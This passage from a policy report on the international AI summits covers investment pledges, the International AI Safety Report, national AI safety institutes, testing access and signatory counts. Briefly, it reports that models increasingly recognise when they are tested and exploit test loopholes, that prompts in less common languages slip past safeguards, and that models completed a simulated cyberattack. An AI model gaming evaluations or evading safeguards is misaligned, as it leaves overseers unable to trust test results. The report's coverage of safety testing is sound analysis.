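| Microsoft | $50 billion across the whole Global South | Until 2030 |
| Google | $15 billion for an AI hub in Visakhapatnam | Already planned before the summit |
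| Investors led by Blackstone | $600 million for Neysa, an Indian AI cloud company | – |

The Indian companies Reliance and Adani together account for $210 billion. If they spread their spending evenly, they would invest a little over $50 billion in the first two years, so most of Vaishnaw's $200 billion would have to come from elsewhere or arrive unusually early.

Some of the money had also been committed earlier. Singh and colleagues listed Google's hub among the summit's investment announcements, but India's Press Information Bureau had included it in a list of existing commitments on 8 February, eight days before the summit opened. Microsoft's $50 billion is for developing countries in general, so India cannot count all of it. Published totals for the summit may differ because they treat such cases differently.

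None of these figures measures money already spent. A company can delay, shrink or cancel a data centre, and a pledge that lasts until 2035 will be hard to judge for years. The Indian government's own target is easier to check. It aimed to have 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, in its national computing programme by the end of 2026. In February its public portal offered about 38,000.

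### Complaints about the summit, and the replies

India opened the summit to the public, and it was far larger than the others. Brookings put attendance at 300,000 and Singh and colleagues at about 600,000, compared with about 150 at Bletchley Park. The crowds left delegates sitting in gridlocked traffic, and Sharma (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, called the event "quite chaotic", with protests, stolen exhibits and a controversy over a Chinese robot dog.

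Sharma also thought more people had been able to take part, and the organisers made the same argument. According to Brookings, S. Krishnan, the senior official at the technology ministry, told participants that India had deliberately given ordinary people access to leading thinkers in AI. This answers an old complaint from unions and campaigners, who had called the first summit a closed event. It is a weaker answer to people who came to negotiate. Opening an exhibition to students gives the students no influence over the text, which governments had largely settled before the exhibition began.

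The same commentary described the summit as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", although its contributors had taken part and liked much of it. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Fortune that anyone who saw only the photographs would think the summit was about Silicon Valley's impact in India. Away from the cameras, he had found "real hunger" for open-source AI that suits local cultures. In NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, said it was good for the world to see AI as more than a race between the United States and China, and that India was rejecting the idea of a two-country race more confidently than any other country.

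Others doubted that India had escaped the race. *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) argues that developing countries were still offering their resources, land and populations to help other people's AI grow, and calls Pax Silica an especially stark example. Mistral AI's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, warned in his speech that every government and hospital using AI needs control of the "turn-on and turn-off button", because a foreign supplier could withdraw its service. Mensch sells an alternative to American models, so he has an interest in the argument, but countries that accept the American offer will still have to consider that risk.

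The most serious complaint was about safety, with Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reporting criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public. India's defenders could point to the attention safety received outside the text. Vaishnaw called for "collective solutions for mitigating risks", in remarks quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Yoshua Bengio presented the new edition of the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, and several organisations held sessions on how to test AI systems that are becoming too capable for existing tests.

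Safety was discussed at the summit mainly among experts and in side events, as it had been in Paris. India could have asked governments to agree to one sentence welcoming Bengio's report, without committing them to act on it. One or two governments might then have refused to sign, and India preferred to have more signatories.

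## Which lasting institutions have the summits produced?

Three institutions have outlasted the meetings: the International AI Safety Report, the national AI safety institutes, and the network that links the institutes. Governments commissioned the Report at the Bletchley Park summit, and the Seoul summit did much to create the network. The summits played a smaller part in creating the institutes, because each government set up its own, and Sunak announced the British one a week before the Bletchley summit. The Paris summit added the Current AI foundation, which works on public-interest AI rather than risk.

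### The International AI Safety Report

The Report reviews existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. It does not include original testing or recommend policies.

Sunak had wanted something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose member governments approve its main summaries line by line. Governments have less control over the AI version. Each of the 30 countries that Britain invited to Bletchley Park can nominate one expert to an advisory panel, as can the EU, the OECD and the UN, according to the UK government's list of members, *International AI Safety Report*. Canada chose its chief science adviser, and Brazil chose a professor of computer science. Australia chose a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Panel members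 also promote the findings at home.

More than 30 people write the Report, and outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to the government nominees, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. Reviewers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Royal Society. The writers decide which comments to accept. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) says that the experts had "full discretion" over the content. They can therefore publish a finding that a government dislikes, but a government does not endorse anything in the Report by nominating an expert.

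There have been three editions and two shorter updates:

| Date | Edition | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | A first assessment, in time for the Seoul summit |
| January 2025 | First full report | Risks of general-purpose AI, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects |
| October 2025 | First Key Update | New developments in capabilities and risks |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update | Technical safeguards and companies' risk management |
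| February 2026 | Second full report | "Emerging risks" from the most capable models |

The updates began because a yearly report was too slow, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl admitted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The second full report was narrower than the first. It left out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the new UN scientific panel. This brought the Report closer to the original Bletchley Park agenda while the summits were moving away from it.

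Twenty-nine countries nominated experts for the Report's 2026 edition, including China and three Southeast Asian states: Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore. The United States had supported the first edition but declined to back the second, and it nominated no one. American researchers can still contribute, and several of the largest American AI companies reviewed the draft. But the Report no longer has an official link to the government with the most influence over those companies.

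Two of its findings show how far a review of the evidence can help. The first concerns biological weapons, which ministers had singled out in Seoul. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such weapons. An official can reasonably conclude that the risk is worth preparing for. Whether a novice could build a weapon this way is still unsettled, because the companies' tests may not be good enough to rule it out even if it is impossible.

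The second finding is that models have become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them, and to exploit loopholes in the test, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. This also makes it harder to trust a reassuring result from any tester, including the government institutes. Bengio told Transformer, in the piece *Yoshua Bengio*, that a number of such concerns had been "only theoretical" until that year.

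The Report considers it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in ineffective rules by acting early or leave people unprotected by waiting. The Report can reduce disagreement about the facts, but governments still have to decide how much risk to accept.

### The AI safety institutes

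The United States announced its own institute around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, and others followed. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help. The network includes only eight countries besides Britain, plus the EU. ASEAN leaders have also agreed to create a regional network.

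The summits probably affected when governments set up AI safety institutes more than whether they did so. They gave governments an occasion to announce an institute, as France did when it hosted the Paris summit, and gave each institute others to work with. But no summit text required a country to set one up, and each institute still depends on its own government for money and instructions.

The two oldest institutes and the network have all dropped the word "safety" from their names:

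| Body | First name | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute, from February 2025 |
| United States | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), from 2025; Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), from 2026 |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, from December 2025 |

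Singapore and Canada have kept "safety" in their institutes' names. The names are a poor guide to the institutes' work. Britain's institute still studies subjects beyond security in the narrow sense, such as how AI models persuade people.

The American institute has changed more. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear politics could now influence the institute's findings, though others think a closer link to the president could bring it more attention and money.

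The centre still does technical work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that in October 2026 the American company Scale AI published a chemistry test it had developed with the centre. The test has 600 questions about knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses, and Scale tried it on about 30 models. The models often recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered anyway. This is useful evidence about safeguards, but a company published it, and the government has been less open about its own procedures. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

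### What governments learn from the tests

Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing whether an AI model can carry out a cyberattack. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, completed the attack, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in just over five hours without human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

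The simulated company had no security staff to fight back, and the testers had turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with attacks. A real attacker would usually face both obstacles. But the institute called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models' new behaviour led it to think they could do more. A government preparing its defences needs to know what the models can do, and a company selling them has less reason to find out.

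The AI Security Institute also measures how quickly such capabilities spread. In a comparison on its website, it found that leading open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government can use the gap to estimate how long it has to prepare before a capability that one company controls is available to everyone.

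At the end of November 2026 the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that they concluded AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but said they were "highly uncertain". Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee when he called for an agreement among the G20 countries. He is also opening the institute's expertise to other countries, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. That could matter most to governments that cannot afford a testing team.

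### How access depends on companies and Washington

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit Britain's institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, but the institute still has no legal power to demand access to models and relies on developers' goodwill.

This arrangement proved fragile in September 2026. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute their newest models until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a group of American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, responded to concerns about access by saying that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

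An American official gave security as the reason, saying the government wanted to check the systems before sharing them with partners. That is a sensible concern if a model can find weaknesses in computer networks, but British officials would then see a model only after the American government had checked it, possibly too late to influence its release. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

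Washington later reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that Britain regained access after 17 days. That is exactly the time between the first press report of the request and the report of its reversal, so the real interruption may have been longer. De Zoete had acknowledged the missing Anthropic model earlier in September.

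American officials also depend partly on companies' cooperation, but the companies have strong reasons to listen to their own government. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the American government's request, to allow time for assessments. Britain has been in a weaker position despite having the stronger institute, because the companies and their most important regulator are in the United States.

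A British law could require companies to let the institute test a model before they sell it in Britain. The law might still not secure early access if a developer launched elsewhere first or if Washington objected. Britain would then have to decide whether to keep the model off its market, which would be costly for its businesses.

### The international network

The network planned in the Seoul Statement of Intent first met in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All but Kenya had supported the Seoul text. Germany and Italy had also supported it but did not join the network as separate members. The overlap in membership and the short gap between the two events make Seoul the best example of a summit text that led to a working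 body.

China is not a member of the network, although its nominee advises on the International AI Safety Report. The United States is a member but has no nominee on the report's 2026 advisory panel. Singapore is the only Southeast Asian member.

Singapore also helped run the network's joint testing exercises, in which several institutes test the same models and compare their methods. If two institutes get different results from one model, they can look for the cause in their prompts, translations or marking, and correct it before a government relies on either result. Joint exercises are well suited to testing models in many languages, because a single institute would struggle to find enough qualified speakers.

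In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, changed the network's name and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* called this a renewed focus on the science of measurement. It also described trust as a way to speed up AI adoption. That aim is easier to reconcile with current American policy than a warning about catastrophe.

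The members then published eight points of agreement in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most are basic good practice. Testers should state their purpose in advance, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, report how uncertain their results are, and consider different languages and cultures. The members could not agree on how flexible a standard report form should be. They also left open how much testers should reveal when the details might help someone misuse a model.

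They turned some of this into detailed guidance in July 2026, when they met again in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), named after the network's new initials, takes outside testers through an automated test. Suppose a tester wants to know how much a model understands about cyberattacks. The guidance recommends these steps:

1. Write down why the test is necessary and define exactly what it should measure.
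2. Choose an existing set of questions, and check that they are neither too easy nor too hard.
3. Find out whether the model may have seen the answers in training.
4. Try different prompts, since an unsuitable prompt can make a capable model look weak.
5. If another AI model marks the answers, have people check a sample of its marks.

A shared method of this kind would let a government in Nairobi or Singapore understand a British result without repeating the whole test. It does not tell anyone what result is too dangerous. The members also left the interpretation of results out of the guidance, along with several of the most difficult kinds of test:

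- tests of AI agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks
- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- studies of how much a model improves a person's ability to do something
- tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way

The risk thresholds planned in Seoul would have needed tests of the last two kinds. Two years later, the network had a method for simpler tests but no agreed method for either of these. Its members plan to work on agents next.

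The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that some of the institutes have written papers on the open questions. Singapore's institute examined how to test a whole AI system, including the conditions in which people use it, rather than only the model. Canada's argued for openness about methods while withholding the most dangerous chemical, biological and cyber material. The French institute advised testers with little money to ask first which decision the result could change, and then to begin with a small test.

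The United States has reasons to stay in the network even though it rejects global governance of AI. The July guidance draws heavily on a draft standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of the American centre. In February, NIST (2026) said the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. If other countries adopt American testing methods, American companies will face fewer unfamiliar tests abroad.

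### What would happen without British money

Most governments could not replace these bodies on their own. The UN's scientific panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel also called the institutions needed for independent assessments "embryonic", as quoted in The Indian Express's *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. A small country can read the International AI Safety Report and the network's guidance for free, and use Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software. Without these resources, it would have to rely much more on companies' claims about their own products.

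One British ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, plays a large part in these institutions. One of its directorates, the AI Security Institute, coordinates the international network and provides the Report's secretariat together with Mila, a Canadian research institute. The British government also commissioned the Report, according to IISD, a think tank that follows international negotiations.

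The American centre could not easily take over the British institute's work, because it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. A cut to that budget could therefore weaken the testing, the Report and the network at the same time. The network might be the least affected, because several members have their own institutes and could coordinate it instead. The Report would need another government to pay for its staff, and no other member has Britain's record of testing frontier models before release.

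## Who is invited, who comes and who signs?

Being invited to a summit, attending it and signing its declaration are different things, though news reports often treat them as one. The United States and Britain took part in the Paris summit but refused to sign its statement. New Zealand was on the guest list for Bletchley Park but did not sign the declaration until almost a year later. Chile signed at Bletchley Park but is not on the list of confirmed guests that the UK government had updated the day before. Counting Britain, 28 governments were due to attend Bletchley Park and 28 countries signed the declaration, but the two lists differ slightly.

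A country can sign a summit text without sending a large delegation, because its officials can approve the text from their own capital, as those of the EU's member states did before the Paris summit.

None of the declarations records who was invited. A country missing from the signatories may have refused to sign, stayed away or never been invited, and the declaration alone does not show which.

### How the guest list grew

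Britain kept its summit small, partly because of the venue's size. Matt Clifford, one of its main planners, expected attendees to be split roughly between ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023).

Mostly the same governments took part in the Seoul summit six months after Bletchley. Mexico is the only country listed in the ministers' statement that was on neither the British guest list nor the Bletchley Declaration.

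France and India invited far more people, but their attendance figures need some care. The Paris Statement mentions participants from over 100 countries, including researchers, company staff and campaigners, so a country could count because one of its scientists came, even if its government sent nobody. About 118 countries took part in New Delhi, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). At the end of the summit, India announced that 86 countries had signed, about 30 fewer than took part.

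### Why the counts differ

| Text | Countries | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28, or 29 with New Zealand | EU |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 | EU |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 | EU |
| Paris Statement | 58 or 61, depending on the version | EU, African Union Commission |
| New Delhi Declaration | 86 at first, later 90 | EU, International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD) |

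Some of the confusion over signatory numbers comes from counting the EU as a country, or from using only one of the two Seoul texts. CSIS, for example, counted 29 signatories for Bletchley Park and 11 for Seoul. Both figures include the EU, and the Seoul figure leaves out the ministers' statement, which many more countries joined.

The Paris figures are the hardest to reconcile. On 11 February 2025 the French president's office issued a list with 73 numbered entries. The first 58 were countries, but Estonia appears twice, so the list names only 57. The copy from the Prime Minister of Canada lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, bringing the total to 58. Newspapers had already reported 58 on the day, and BOOM's *India, France Lead AI Summit as US, UK Refuse to Sign Declaration* noted that more countries might join.

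Later reports gave higher numbers. Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* counted 63 signatories, made up of 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64, including the Vatican. It is unclear why the counts differ. Late joiners cannot fully explain it, because South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and the Vatican are on the 58-country list but missing from the list of 61.

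The New Delhi figures are easier to follow, because India announced most of the additions:

- **20 February 2026.** The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected at least 70 signatories, as Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, reported for TIME.
- **21 February.** He announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). That makes 88 names.
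- **24 February.** Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, which brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).
- **Later.** India's Ministry of External Affairs added Colombia, so its list now has 92 names, 90 of them countries.

The declaration may have come out late because governments were still deciding whether to endorse it, which would fit Vaishnaw's low estimate on the 20th. The copy posted by the Indian Embassy in Belgrade lists 89 names, including Bangladesh but not the three Latin American countries that joined late, so it probably dates from between the two announcements.

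Some headlines also gave wrong counts. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted the EU and IFAD as nations. Global Government Forum reported "89 countries and the EU", which is the same list of 91 without IFAD. The Pioneer's headline says 81 but its article says 88, so the headline is presumably a misprint.

### Which countries signed every time

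Eighteen countries and the EU are listed as backing all four of the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts, based on the Paris list that Canada published. For Seoul, this counts the ministers' statement, because only ten countries backed the leaders' text. The total is nineteen countries if New Zealand's late signature counts. The longer Paris list omits the United Arab Emirates, which lowers these totals to seventeen and eighteen.

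The original 28 Bletchley signatories have gone on to do the following:

| Later record | Countries |
|---|---|
| Signed all four texts | Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Netherlands, Rwanda, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates |
| Missed only Paris | Israel, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, United Kingdom, United States |
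| Missed only Seoul | Brazil, China, Ireland |
| Missed only New Delhi | Nigeria |
| Missed both Paris and New Delhi | Türkiye |

The group that began the series has largely stayed together. But the United States and China have signed the same text only twice, at Bletchley Park and in New Delhi. China did not sign in Seoul, and the United States did not sign in Paris.

Signing at every summit is weak evidence of a consistent policy. The eighteen governments that did so supported a plan for risk thresholds in Seoul, then endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that does not contain the word "risk".

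### China's place in the series

China's government attended the Bletchley Park summit, and the British guest list also included the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two of the country's largest technology companies, Alibaba and Tencent.

China did not join the ministers' statement in Seoul, and the text does not make clear why. China may have objected to the ministers recognising a role for themselves in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models developed in their own countries, which would have applied to Chinese companies. It may also have disliked being excluded from the leaders' session the day before. The Chinese company Zhipu AI still signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

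China was much more visible in Paris than in New Delhi. It signed the Paris statement, and its delegation used the summit to launch the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Chinese delegation in New Delhi was smaller, gave fewer speeches and mostly repeated earlier positions, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) by IAPS, an American think tank that studies AI policy.

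Months before the summit, S. Krishnan, an official at India's technology ministry, confirmed that India had formally invited China, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit* (2025). Perrigo's description of China as "all but absent" is slightly too strong, since Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, addressed the plenary session on 19 February. He presented President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Chen held the same rank in the same ministry as Wu Zhaohui, China's representative at Bletchley Park, so China's presence looks thin mainly by comparison with Paris.

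IAPS gave the Chinese New Year holiday, which overlapped with the summit, as one possible reason for China's low profile. It also cited pre-summit reports that China meant to observe and learn without dominating. Chen promoted the World AI Conference in Shanghai but did not mention the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which was announced at that conference the year before. The holiday may explain the small delegation, but it is little indication of China's interest in the declaration, which China signed.

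### Africa, Latin America and small states

The number of signatories has more than tripled since Bletchley Park, but not evenly. These counts come from the published lists, with Canada's version for Paris:

| Text | Countries | EU members | African states | Latin American and Caribbean states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (original list) | 28 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
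| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Paris Statement | 58 | 27 | 7 | 4 |
| New Delhi Declaration (latest list) | 90 | 27 | 12 | 13 |

CSIS called the Paris text the most inclusive up to that point, and it did have the most signatories. It had thirty more countries than the Bletchley text, but 21 of that increase came from EU members. Their separate signatures added little, because the EU had already signed at Bletchley Park on behalf of the whole bloc. The change in New Delhi was more substantial, because the number of signatories from outside the EU rose from 31 to 63.

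Latin America and the Caribbean's share grew the most, from 7% of the countries on the Paris list to 14% in New Delhi. Africa's share hardly changed, from 11% at Bletchley Park to 13% in New Delhi, although Africa has 54 of the UN's 193 member states. Nigeria and South Africa, two of its largest economies, signed in Paris but are not on the New Delhi list. Their reasons are not clear from the lists, and a missing signature does not show that a government opposed the text.

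Almost no small states took part in the first summits. The least populous countries to sign at Bletchley Park or in Seoul had populations about the size of those of Ireland, New Zealand and Singapore. Monaco, Malta and Luxembourg signed in Paris, and Bhutan, the Maldives, Seychelles, Suriname and Fiji later signed in New Delhi.

These governments could endorse the text, but a signature is poor evidence that they helped write it. The exhibition in New Delhi gives a rough idea of the difference in resources. India's Press Information Bureau described pavilions from twelve individual countries, including Australia, Russia and Estonia, and one shared by African countries.

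The imbalance was greater among guests from outside government. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) welcomed the presence of low- and middle-income countries at Bletchley Park, but called the Global South's representation outside governments "middling at best". Of the 46 academic and civil society bodies on the British guest list, only the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights came from Africa, and only the National University of Córdoba, in Argentina, came from Latin America.

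Even if poorer countries were fairly represented, they would have limited influence over the most advanced models. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Perrigo that development is so concentrated in the United States, with "a little bit in China", that nothing forces those two countries to include others in the discussion. He was explaining why global action might be a "moot point" for America's allies, but the problem is worse for countries without an AI industry.

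### Companies, researchers and campaigners

Academic and campaigning organisations were the largest group at Bletchley Park, with 46 attending, compared with 40 from industry, 27 visiting governments and seven multilateral bodies. Half of the industry organisations had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

The numbers are misleading about influence, however, because only governments and companies joined the understanding on testing. The companies were needed because they owned the models, but independent researchers, who could discuss the risks on the first day, had no formal part in the main agreement on the second. In Seoul, they and civil society groups had no text of their own equivalent to the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

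France gave outside groups the most formal role. They joined governments in the working groups before the summit, and several appeared with governments on the first list of signatories in Paris, including the European consumer organisation BEUC, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the French university Sciences Po and one AI company, Hugging Face. The version that Canada published dropped all of them and kept only the EU and the African Union Commission alongside the countries. No other declaration in the series has listed companies or campaigners as signatories, even briefly.

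Company chiefs were again central to the summit in New Delhi. Prime Minister Narendra Modi posed for photographs with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many companies announced deals with Indian partners. The organisers admitted the public for the first few days, then restricted entry at short notice, apparently for security. As a result, the three executives spoke to a hall more than half empty, Perrigo reported. Long queues had also kept some delegates from panels where they were due to speak.

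Campaigners disagreed about what their presence had achieved. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told Perrigo that she liked the summit's slogan about welfare and happiness for all and doubted that a credible Western summit would have used it. The technology lawyer Mishi Choudhary was less impressed, saying she was "still waiting for discussions on job eliminations, power infrastructure, and impact on artists".

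## Which Southeast Asian states have taken part, and why not the others?

Six of Southeast Asia's eleven states have signed at least one text from the summit series. Singapore has signed all five, counting the two Seoul texts separately, and Indonesia has signed four. Brunei, Laos, Malaysia, Timor-Leste and Vietnam have signed none, although Vietnam sent a delegation to Paris and Malaysia's digital minister spoke in New Delhi.

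| State | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul leaders, 2024 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei | – | – | – | – | – |
| Cambodia | – | – | – | Signed | Signed |
| Indonesia | Signed | – | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Laos | – | – | – | – | – |
| Malaysia | – | – | – | – | – |
| Myanmar | – | – | – | – | Signed |
| Philippines | Signed | – | Signed | – | Signed |
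| Singapore | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Thailand | – | – | – | Signed | – |
| Timor-Leste | – | – | – | – | – |
| Vietnam | – | – | – | – | – |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The region is not under-represented by number of countries. Its eleven states make up about 6% of the UN's members, and they were 11% of the original signatories at Bletchley Park, 7% in Paris and just under 6% in New Delhi. But Singapore and Indonesia account for nine of the sixteen signatures in the table, so most of the region's states have signed few of the texts or none.

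Vietnam and Timor-Leste did not sign the Paris Statement, but a footnote names them as members of a separate pact, so anyone who searches the document for them could mistake them for signatories. Cambodia did sign, but it is missing from the first published list of signatories.

The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the Philippines and Singapore as participants but not Indonesia, which is named in the ministers' statement. The list also omits seven other governments named in the statement, including Kenya and Mexico. Either the list is incomplete or some governments supported the statement without taking part in the summit.

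The New Delhi column could still change, because India has kept adding signatories. The copy posted by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, already listed all five from Southeast Asia, and the countries that India's Ministry of External Affairs has added since are all in Latin America.

### How Singapore joined the inner group

Singapore's prime minister at the time, Lee Hsien Loong, joined the second day at Bletchley Park by video, and his minister for communications and information, Josephine Teo, went in person. Lee and Sunak had launched a strategic partnership between their countries in September 2023, agreeing to work on international standards for technologies such as AI. *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit* (2023), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presented the invitation as following from that partnership. Lee planned to describe Singapore's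 approach to AI as practical and based on risk, and to argue for involving many different groups in safety work.

Singapore also chaired a session at the summit, according to *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, a Brookings Institution commentary by Ee and Kraprayoon (2025). The National University of Singapore was the only Southeast Asian organisation outside government on the UK government's guest list.

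Singapore joined the understanding on testing, the leaders' declaration in Seoul and the international network of AI safety institutes. No other Southeast Asian government has joined any of them. Singapore's main contribution has been expertise in testing, especially in languages that American and British testers often neglect. It did not get in by owning models, since none of the leading frontier developers is Singaporean.

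Teo took three projects of this kind to Paris. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at the 2025 AI Action Summit* (2025) describes them:

- A joint report with Japan assessed how safely large language models behave in ten languages.
- A second report covered a *red-teaming* exercise, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It involved several languages and cultures in the Asia-Pacific region and found significant socio-economic biases, which were particularly prominent outside English.
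- The Global AI Assurance Pilot was meant to find good ways of testing applications built on generative AI. Singapore planned to share what it had learned at a technology conference in May 2025.

Language matters for security as well as fairness. Ee and Kraprayoon explain that a prompt in a less common language can get past safeguards that work in English. A criminal anywhere could use that weakness, so better testing in Thai or Malay also protects people who speak neither. As an example of the work needed, the commentary cites Typhoon2-Safety, a program that screens Thai text for harmful content.

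Singapore could have published its reports without a summit, since it had already done the work with Japan and others. The Paris summit let it present safety testing to governments and companies, though the meeting's joint text contained little on the subject.

### Indonesia and the Philippines

Indonesia and the Philippines have taken part in the summits from the beginning, but their role is harder to follow. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a study by Brookings and the non-profit AI Safety Asia, identifies Hammam Riza as a delegate for Indonesia at the British summit. Riza leads an Indonesian organisation for AI research and industrial innovation. Indonesia's signatures on four texts show that it wanted to take part, but the texts differ so much that the signatures are poor evidence of what it wanted from the summits.

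The Philippines' secretary of information and communications technology, Ivan John Uy, took part in the ministers' meeting in Seoul. He called on governments to prioritise safety, encourage innovation and include everyone. Those were the three headings of the statement he was supporting, so his remarks are little evidence of any separate Philippine position.

Both countries had a more definite role before the New Delhi summit. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Southeast Asian Countries Advance International AI Collaboration and Adoption* (2026) reports that Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore co-chaired working groups on economic growth and social good, human capital, and science. If the groups are listed in the same order as the countries, Indonesia co-chaired the group on economic growth and social good, and the Philippines co-chaired the one on human capital. Singapore's role is consistent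 with that order: its Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026) confirms that Singapore co-chaired the science group with India and Canada.

Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines co-chaired groups on growth, skills and research. These are natural priorities for Indonesia and the Philippines, which have large young workforces and no frontier developers of their own. None of the three co-chaired the group on secure and trusted AI, even though Singapore has more experience of safety testing than most countries in the summit series.

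Like the United States, the Philippines has signed at every summit except Paris. It may have followed Washington's lead as an American treaty ally, but the alliance alone cannot explain the missing signature, because Thailand is also a treaty ally and signed in Paris. A small delegation, no delegation or a slow approval process in Manila would explain it equally well.

### The newcomers in Paris and New Delhi

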